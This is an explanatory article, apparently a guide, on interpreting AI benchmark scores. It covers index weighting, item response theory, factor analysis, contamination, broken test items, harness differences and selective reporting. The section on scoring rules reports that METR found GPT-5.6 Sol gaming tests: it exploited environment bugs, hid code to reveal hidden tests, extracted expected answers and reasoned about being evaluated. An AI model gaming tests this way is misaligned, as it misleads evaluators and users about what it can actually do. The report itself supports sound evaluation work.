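Model B is 31 points ahead on HLE-Diamond, which adds 31 × 0.10 = 3.1 points to its total. It loses the same amount on the two coding tests, where it is only 16 and 7 points behind. The two models have equal index scores, even though A is the better choice for a programmer and B is the better choice for someone with difficult academic questions.

A small gap between real models is just as ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points on the index and Gemini 4 Neon has 61. Fable could be four points better on every test, or level on eight tests and 27 points ahead on FrontierCode. On a test with a 5% weight, a lead like the 2.5 points that Anthropic reported for Gemini 4 Carbon on AutomationBench would add only about an eighth of a point to the index.

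Changing the weights can change which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for particular professions, which combine many of the same tests with different weights. The Engineering Index gives 30% to engineering questions from AA-Omniscience, 20% to science, 20% to HLE-Diamond, 15% to coding and 15% to AA-Briefcase. If the two coding tests count equally within their 15%, and the invented models also tie on the engineering questions, B now leads A by about 4.5 points. An index for the reader's own profession is a better starting point than the general one, though it is still an average.

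#### Why the lowest score may not be the weakness

A percentage means something different on each test, so the model's lowest score in the table isn't necessarily its weak point.

GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 marking criteria, about 13 per task, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 51% of the tasks (0.95¹³). At 98% per criterion, it would pass about 77%. A model that scores 51% could therefore be meeting nearly all of the criteria.

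AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for the objectives a model completes, but no credit for a task in which the model does something it had to avoid. AA-Briefcase's main result is an Elo rating, a number based on comparisons between pairs of competitors, as in chess. To convert this to a percentage for the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index.

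Comparing models on the same test, across a row, is safer, but some differences are still too small to mean much. The index uses only 40 of CritPt's problems, so each is worth 2.5 points on that test and a quarter of a point on the index. Artificial Analysis runs each problem five times, which reduces the effect of luck in a model's answers, but another 40 problems might still have suited a different model better. Averaging nine tests reduces some of this luck, but a profile loses that benefit because it shows each test's score separately. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, warn that even combined leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise.

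### The Epoch index: one capability value for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, corrects for difficulty by estimating it. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, and each model has a single capability value, *C*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

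score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
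|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model with 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI is equally good at both, even though its WeirdML score is lower, because each score corresponds to an ECI of about 150. A model with 59% on both would be weaker on ARC-AGI, where that score corresponds to an ECI of only about 147.

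#### Fitting all the values together

The method estimates every capability, difficulty and slope from benchmark scores alone, and most of those scores are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. The fitting started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then adjusted them all together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

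This method can compare two models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model took an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model took only the medium benchmark's much harder successor. If a third model took both the medium benchmark and the hard one, we can use its scores to estimate how much harder the second is and put the old and new models on the same scale. These estimates are poor when few benchmark results connect the models, so Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer results.

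The scores determine only the relative spacing of the capability and difficulty values. Adding 10 to all of these values would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has also replaced the original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as an average. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because a score near either end shows only that the benchmark was too hard or too easy.

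*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers present AI capabilities, notes that when a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different effort settings, the ECI uses the highest. The ECI is therefore closer to a model's best performance than to what a user will usually get.

#### How well one value describes a model

Ho and colleagues tested whether the capability values predicted METR's time horizons, which were outside the data. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest. The *R*² was 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test, the median *R*² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, did worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are mostly in software. A model's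 overall capability can therefore be a better predictor of its result on a new kind of task than its score on the single test that looks most relevant.

The capability value also accounts for much of the variation within benchmarks. The average *R*² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The fit used these same scores, so the *R*² values are evidence that one number describes the data well, but they don't show how well it would predict new results.

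The remaining errors help identify a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability value implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that includes images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that combine text with other media. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the procedure still works. A reader can calculate the score expected for a model's overall level on each benchmark, then look for benchmarks where the actual score is far from it.

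Epoch AI does something similar for whole subjects. Its mathematics and software indexes, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from that subject's benchmarks alone. A model with a general ECI of 150 and a mathematics ECI of 145 does about as well at mathematics as an all-round model with a general ECI of 145. Comparing the two scores may be the easiest way to find a strength or weakness from published data, but Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a subject, so one unusual result can change the subject score considerably.

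Profiles of this sort can also miss weaknesses that all models share. As Epoch AI notes, the method measures how hard tasks are for other language models, not for people. If every model were bad at reading clocks, a clock-reading benchmark would be rated as highly difficult, and no model would appear to have a weakness. A reader deciding whether to give a task to a model or a person also needs a human baseline, such as the one Morris and colleagues use.

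### Is there more than one ability?

Models that do well on one current benchmark tend to do well on the others, which makes a list of strengths and weaknesses much less useful. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's mathematics score is therefore nearly as informative about its coding as another coding score would be.

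Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing this general ability. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then finds further sums that account for what remains. The first component accounts for about half the variation. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it measures how good a model is overall.

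The second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long job, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because five versions of Claude scored highest on it, while five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, scored lowest. To see how much of this could be chance, Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random numbers. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the remaining components looked like noise.

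The other half of the variation may still be meaningful. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the results of the five most similar models, which probably makes models look more alike than they are. A narrow weakness, such as in Tamil grammar, also wouldn't show up if no benchmark in the collection tested it.

A strong general component does not show that one underlying ability causes success at everything. Epoch AI considers two explanations. Improving a model at one task may make it better at unrelated ones. Or scores may rise together because developers are working on many unrelated skills at once, since customers want them all. High scores elsewhere are a good reason to expect success on an unusual task if the first explanation is right, but a poor one if the second is right and no developer has worked on anything like that task. Epoch AI regards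 Claudiness as slight evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

#### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Factor analysis is a related technique that psychologists use to study human intelligence. It looks for latent factors, which are abilities that nobody measures directly but that would explain why certain test results rise and fall together. Unlike principal component analysis, it allows each test to have its own errors, caused for example by an odd answer format. It has not yet produced an agreed list of abilities for language models. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that one 2023 study found three factors, which it called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another from the same year found a single general one. The blog argues that the results differ partly because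 of the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need different ones.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the general factor mostly measured size. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so researchers may mistake the effect of size for intelligence in a factor analysis. Kearns used the results of 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include counting objects, recognising sarcasm and following a series of swaps.

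The "structured capabilities model" in the thesis makes two changes to ordinary factor analysis. It allows a model's size, measured by the number of its internal parameters, to influence its abilities, and it assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor responsible for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. With both changes, there were three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%:

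- The first was strongest on simple counting, simple formulas and detecting sentiment.
- The second was strongest on humour, sarcasm and judgments about causes, and also contributed to logical reasoning.
- The third was strongest on keeping track of things over several steps, and only the largest models had much of it.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size, but another result in the thesis makes this doubtful. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size found almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size did improve the balance between accuracy and simplicity on two standard statistical measures, but it isn't needed to find three abilities.

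Kearns tested whether the abilities are useful for prediction by removing one task at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the removed task to estimate how much each ability mattered for that task, and tried to predict the top 20%. The table shows the average squared error over all 19 tasks, on a transformed scale, so the figures aren't percentages.

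| Prediction based on | Average error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model predicted better than size alone on every task, but its lead over principal components is much less convincing. It did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, about 70% of the difference between the averages comes from a single task, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance well over half the time (*p* = 0.637).

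This predictive model can't be used to profile GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because their developers don't publish parameter counts. The leaderboard also closed in March 2025, and its multiple-choice puzzles have little in common with the work language models do now. The more lasting result is that a language model's scores on other tasks predict its performance on a new task much better than its size does.

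### When the name of a skill is misleading

A simpler approach is to trust benchmark designers' labels. If two tests are supposed to measure common-sense reasoning, a model that does well on both should be good at it. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, checked whether tests with the same label agree by comparing the rankings of 52 small models on 37 benchmarks.

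Models sometimes ranked similarly on benchmarks with the same label. Two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, had a rank correlation of 0.855, so a model that was good at one was usually good at the other. But SIQA and PIQA, which both test common-sense reasoning, had a correlation of only 0.058, so a model's rank on one was almost no help in guessing its rank on the other. Three tests of summarising also ended up in three different groups, which means that a model could be good at summarising one kind of text and poor at another.

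All of these models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, so the specific correlations may no longer hold, but the warning about labels still applies. For example, the science category in the Artificial Analysis index contains physics problems and scientific work on the command line. A good result on the command-line work might reflect skill with the command line more than scientific knowledge. In that case, the test would be closer to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is in the coding category. It is safer to describe a strength by the task ("solves research-level physics problems with a definite answer") than by the supposed ability ("good at science"), at least until a second, different test gives the same result.

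### Rating what each task requires

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose rating each task on a set of demand scales, such as how much specialist knowledge or reasoning it requires, instead of relying on benchmark labels. A language model can do the rating, which makes it practical for thousands of tasks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which the model succeeds about half the time.

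Suppose a model has reached level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning, and a legal question requires level 3 in both. The model knows enough law but will probably fail, because the reasoning is too hard for it. Its average score on a legal benchmark couldn't show this, and might even be misleadingly high if most of the questions were about remembering rules.

This resembles the Epoch index, but it measures several abilities instead of one, and it rates a task's difficulty by what the task requires rather than by how other models did on it. A weakness that all models share can therefore show up as a low level on a scale, and someone can rate a new task and get a prediction before any model has tried it.

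However, if the rater overlooks what makes a task hard, the prediction will be wrong even if the ability levels are accurate. One can check a set of scales by predicting results on tasks not used to estimate the abilities, then measuring calibration and discrimination as for a model's own advance estimates. Tasks from a benchmark not used in the estimation provide a harder test, because tasks from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other.

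### Finding the weak branches of a benchmark

Most benchmarks contain many kinds of question, and a model's overall score doesn't show which kinds it does well or badly on. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that on the MATH benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, now an old model, solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. EvalTree is their method for finding such differences automatically.

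The process has four stages:

1. A language model reads every question and writes a short description of the skill it requires.
2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into groups with similar skills, then divides each group again, and continues until only single questions are left. This produces a tree.
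4. The language model names each group by summarising the skills below it, starting with the smallest groups and working upwards.

EvalTree then searches the tree from the top down for groups in which the model's success rate is significantly below a threshold the user sets. With a threshold of 60%, 15 correct answers out of 40 are strong evidence of a weakness, because a model with a true success rate of 60% would do that badly less than 1% of the time. Three correct answers out of 8 are the same percentage but weaker evidence, because the same model would do that badly about 17% of the time.

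A low score for a group isn't enough to call the whole group a weakness, because the problem may be confined to one part of it. If a model is poor at algebra overall but good at the basic arithmetic operations within it, "algebra" is too broad a label for the weakness. EvalTree therefore reports a group only if all of its sufficiently large subgroups are also weak, and otherwise continues down the tree. The same procedure can find strengths by looking for groups that score above a threshold.

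#### How Zeng and colleagues tested it

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval. In the first test, each method identified weaknesses from one part of a benchmark, and the researchers then checked how the models did on other questions that required the same skills. They used MATH and a set of real requests to chatbots. The models consistently did worse on the skills EvalTree had identified than on those identified by the other two methods.

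The first test couldn't show whether EvalTree had missed anything, because nobody knows all the weaknesses of a real model. For the second test, Zeng and colleagues made up results for imaginary models with ten weaknesses on each benchmark. EvalTree recovered these weaknesses more accurately than the other methods at most list lengths, though invented weaknesses may be more clear-cut than real ones.

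The third test was whether the list helped improve a model. Zeng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on extra mathematics problems that targeted the weaknesses EvalTree had found. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when the extra problems covered mathematics in general. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH also cost less with EvalTree. TextDiff cost about 20 times as much in language model usage, and QualEval about 8 times as much.

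EvalTree checks many groups without correcting for the number of checks, so some may still look weak by chance. If 200 groups were exactly at the threshold, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly report about ten of them as weak. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold. Testing the model on new questions from each group before relying on the result also helps.

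A weak branch may also reveal a problem with the benchmark. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, one of the rankings based on visitors' votes, GPT-4 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, in a group of requests about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Reading a few of the actual questions is the best way to avoid mistaking a problem like this for a weakness in the model.

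#### What EvalTree needs from a publisher

EvalTree needs the questions and the model's result on each one. A developer's launch post normally gives only the total score, and the owner of a private test set has a good reason to withhold the questions. In practice, an outsider needs a public benchmark with results for each question, or must run the model on the questions again.

The benchmark also has to be large. AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions, could support quite a detailed tree. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so dividing it into eight groups would leave about eight tasks in each, and even a success rate far below the threshold might be due to chance.

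### From a score to an entry in the profile

For a model released a few weeks ago, usually only a handful of total scores are available, which is too little data for any of the more elaborate methods. A reader can still learn something from these totals by making the same corrections by hand.

Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The benchmark has 132 tasks, so the 6.3-point gap equals about eight tasks. If the two scores were simple success rates on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about six points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models did the same tasks and testers may have run each task more than once. It is still too large to treat the gap as settled by one benchmark that the winner's developer chose to report. The gap would be more convincing if Claude also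 scored higher on a second coding test.

A fair entry would be "Probably better than GPT-6 Astra at changing existing open-source code, according to Anthropic", followed by the score. FrontierCode gives no credit for a change that fails an essential check, so 49.1% can be a good result compared with other models and still mean that a programmer must inspect every change before using it.

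## Where published scores mislead

Published scores reveal a model's strengths and weaknesses only if the scores are sound, and many are not. Some faults raise or lower every model's score by a similar amount. These matter little to someone choosing between two models, but can badly mislead someone deciding whether either is good enough. Other faults favour particular models and can change which one looks better.

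### Contamination

Benchmarks built from public material are the most exposed to contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard test of coding ability, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it was before the issue was resolved, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. The programmers' original solutions are on the internet, and developers train models on this kind of material.

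OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had put together. Its researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 received the official fix and had 15 turns to try different ways of getting the other model to produce it. One judge model rated how much specific information the other model revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Opus quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced the new code and its line numbers when given only a task's identification number.

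This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much their scores benefited. The best clue to the size of the benefit is 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it knew roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the score. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so memory could account for a gain of that size. But GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 without remembering the answers.

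Readers can't probe models this way, but they can check whether the questions were public before developers trained the model. They can also look for a newer or private test of the same skill. If a model's score drops much more than its rivals' scores on the new test, readers have reason to doubt its old score.

#### What happened when an index went private

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, published on 27 October 2026, was the first to give most of its weight (60%) to tests with private questions or answers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell further behind. The best of them had been 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, scored 46, which was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored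 32.

One explanation is that open-weight developers had trained on the old public tests, deliberately or not. Another is that the new tests are harder and show a difference that the old ones were too easy to reveal. Artificial Analysis still uses public tests for the other 40% of the index, so the results on individual tests help to distinguish between these explanations.

| Test | Questions or answers | Best open-weight result | Best result overall | Gap in points |
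|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 37% | 68% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 34% | 63% | 29 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Private | 45% | 72% | 27 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 28% | 46% | 18 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 67% | 67% | 0 |

The two widest gaps are on public tests, where contamination would have helped the open-weight models, so difficulty is the better explanation. The coding scores look more like a sign of contamination. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result of any model on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, while no open-weight model got above 28% on the private FrontierCode. But FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, and a model can be good at making programs work without meeting that standard. The wider gap is a reason to distrust open-weight models' older scores, but it doesn't measure how contaminated those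 scores were.

Comparing public and private questions from the same benchmark is a fairer test. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, it removed the questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, repaired faulty ones and added new ones. Models lost 2 points on average, but the median loss was only 0.6, so most models had gained little from the public questions, while a few fell considerably further. Artificial Analysis has since published a new set of questions, chosen to give the same results as the private ones. If a future model does much better on the public set, that would strongly suggest contamination.

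Private tests are expensive to write, and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Some developers may also have access to a test that others don't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. This gave OpenAI a chance to train on those problems that its competitors didn't have, though it doesn't mean OpenAI did so.

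### Broken test items

Contamination raises scores, but broken items mostly lower them by marking correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified also had broken items, even though three experts had checked every problem before its release. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

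In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't specify. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests reject any solution without a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for. For example, one description asked for a fix to a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked for two other faults because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

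The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a model had trouble with. It comes to 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%, so there was almost no room left for real improvement, and a score well above 84% would have suggested contamination rather than skill.

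OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. A separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249 broken tasks.

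Some of these flaws raise scores because the tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks, or about 587 of 731. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. On the same count, tests that check too little can explain about 30 of those passes. In the others, the model must have met a requirement that the task hid or misdescribed. It could have guessed the requirement from the surrounding code or already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit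 histories, the records of past changes to the code.

#### Errors in a private benchmark

FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, so few people could notice mistakes. Expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem, and when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correction. An AI-assisted review later suggested a far higher rate, and in May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned of fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

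Tier 4, the hardest part, originally had 50 problems, of which 19 were corrected or removed. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a model that answered all 50 problems correctly would have scored 62%. A reader would have mistaken that score for evidence of a serious weakness in research mathematics.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. An error in the answer key usually takes the same point from every good model, so the uncorrected benchmark was a better guide to which model was ahead than to how much mathematics any of them could do.

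If leading models from different developers stall at about the same score and fail the same questions, some of those questions may be broken. A list of corrections on the benchmark's page is reassuring, because a benchmark with no corrections has probably never had a thorough audit.

Audits take a lot of expert time. OpenAI's review of 138 problems needed at least 828 individual assessments. AI agents can do some of the work, but in the SWE-Bench Pro audit the engineers agreed with them about the type of flaw in only 74% of cases. An audit that starts from models' failures is also biased, because it can find correct answers that a test rejected but not wrong answers that the test accepted. Once the publisher has corrected the benchmark, earlier scores are no longer comparable, so someone has to pay to run the old models again.

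### Different harnesses and effort settings

Comparing two accurate scores can mislead when they were measured under different conditions. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, many people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web admits that it made the same comparison in its launch coverage. Astra was tested with the Provider Adapter harness, which gives a model more help than the Standard harness used for Sol.

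Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, so about 55 points of its apparent 92-point improvement over Sol remain when both models use the same harness. The other 37 points come mainly from giving Astra a better harness. Astra is still far ahead of Sol, but the popular comparison made its lead look about two-thirds larger than it is.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which test conditions are fair. ARC Prize compares developers' models using the Standard harness, and believes that a truly general AI should solve the games that way. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that retain reasoning and condense long conversations, because its own products do both. OpenAI has the better argument for someone who will use the model in those products.

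But a developer's own harness makes it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the model. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs, and it built tools for individual games, such as a maze solver. The people who provided the human baseline had no such help, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

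A model's effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. The table gives scores and average costs per task from the launch of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

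Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of any model at max effort, but at low effort it was a point behind Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36 at max. Someone who chose Opus because it led the index and then ran it at low effort to save money would get a much weaker system than GPT-6.1 Sol at max, for a saving of 29 cents per task.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores varied by 10 points across settings on version 4.3 of the index and by 20 points on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the range grew from 20 points to 29. A user therefore can't work out a low-effort score by subtracting a standard amount from the published one.

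The setting usually appears in brackets after the model's name or in a footnote. If a chart doesn't mention it, it is safest to assume the developer used whichever setting gave the best result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows results at several reasoning levels and distinguishes the two harnesses, so readers can find the combination closest to their own. Few publishers can afford to be this thorough. At the prices ARC Prize lists, its twelve runs of Astra cost about $358,500.

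### Scoring rules

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. The choice is usually uncontroversial, but it almost entirely determined the result when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

METR (2026) found that Sol often cheated, and detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task had ruled out. In some attempts, it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

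| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no results on several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so a handful of attempts can change the estimate a lot.

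The lowest estimate is the most useful one for someone who wants work done, since a program that passes its tests without working is no use to them. It may still understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated. Discarding those attempts would fix this if Sol cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do. If it cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do, discarding the attempts would remove failures and overstate its ability.

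METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

Differences in scoring usually have smaller effects but are easier to overlook. Artificial Analysis's data-analysis test, AA-AnalystAgent, gives a model credit for a task only if all five of its attempts are correct. A model that is right 90% of the time on every task would score about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Under the more common rule of averaging over attempts, the same model would score 90%.

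Two organisations can also run the same benchmark in different ways. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 78% on AutomationBench-AA, while Anthropic's launch table gave the newer Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9% on AutomationBench. Differences in testing probably explain much of the gap. Artificial Analysis, which runs the AA version, uses its own private selection of tasks and gives partial credit for unfinished ones, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, though a suffix such as "-AA" is often the only sign of this.

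The choice of grader also affects the result. Language models grade many of the answers in the Artificial Analysis index, and when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded these graders in August, scores rose slightly although the tested models were the same. Claude Opus 5 led that version of the index with 63. Two months later, after several revisions to the index, its successor, Opus 5.5, led with 58. Raschka, whose website reproduces the index, stores the date with the data and checks the index version before updating a score, to avoid mistaking a change in the tests for a change in a model.

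Publishing results under several rules for scoring cheating, as METR did, lets readers choose the rule that suits their purpose, but it leaves no single number to quote. It also depends on the tester noticing the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under METR's usual rule.

### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. The best-known case concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of its head-to-head contests, involving 243 models, and found that a few large developers could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4.

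Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Votes are noisy, so some variants get higher ratings by luck. If this noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants will be rated about 20 points too high on average. If the standard deviation is 50 points, the best will be rated about 100 points too high.

Much of the dispute over the study is about the size of that chance variation. In one of the study's simulations, testing 20 variants raised a rating by 100 points. A rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that this result depends entirely on the variance that Singh and colleagues assumed. In the rebuttal's own simulation of identical submissions, the gain was negligible even after 50 variants. Luck does matter little if each variant collects enough votes. But real variants differ, so a developer that tests 27 of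 them can also find the one whose style voters like best, and that variant may be no better at anything else.

The arena also supplied developers with data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data it had collected, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Even without leaked test questions, a model can learn what arena visitors tend to ask and which answers they prefer, and its rating will then overstate how well it does with other users.

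Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the arena. They disclose in the paper that they began the study after noticing that one of these models seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to read the arena's response closely.

The arena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison was disappointed, because a developer could still test dozens of variants, release the winner and keep quiet about the rest. In a longer response, Arena (the site's present name) disputed several of the study's claims and argued that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. It also promised some changes:

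- Its policy would state openly that every developer may test several variants before release.
- If a developer had tested more than 10 at once, the score would be marked "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.
- It would show which models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that had quietly stopped appearing, compared with 47 on the official list.

By September 2025, LMArena, as the site was then called, was also recording changes to its method in a public log.

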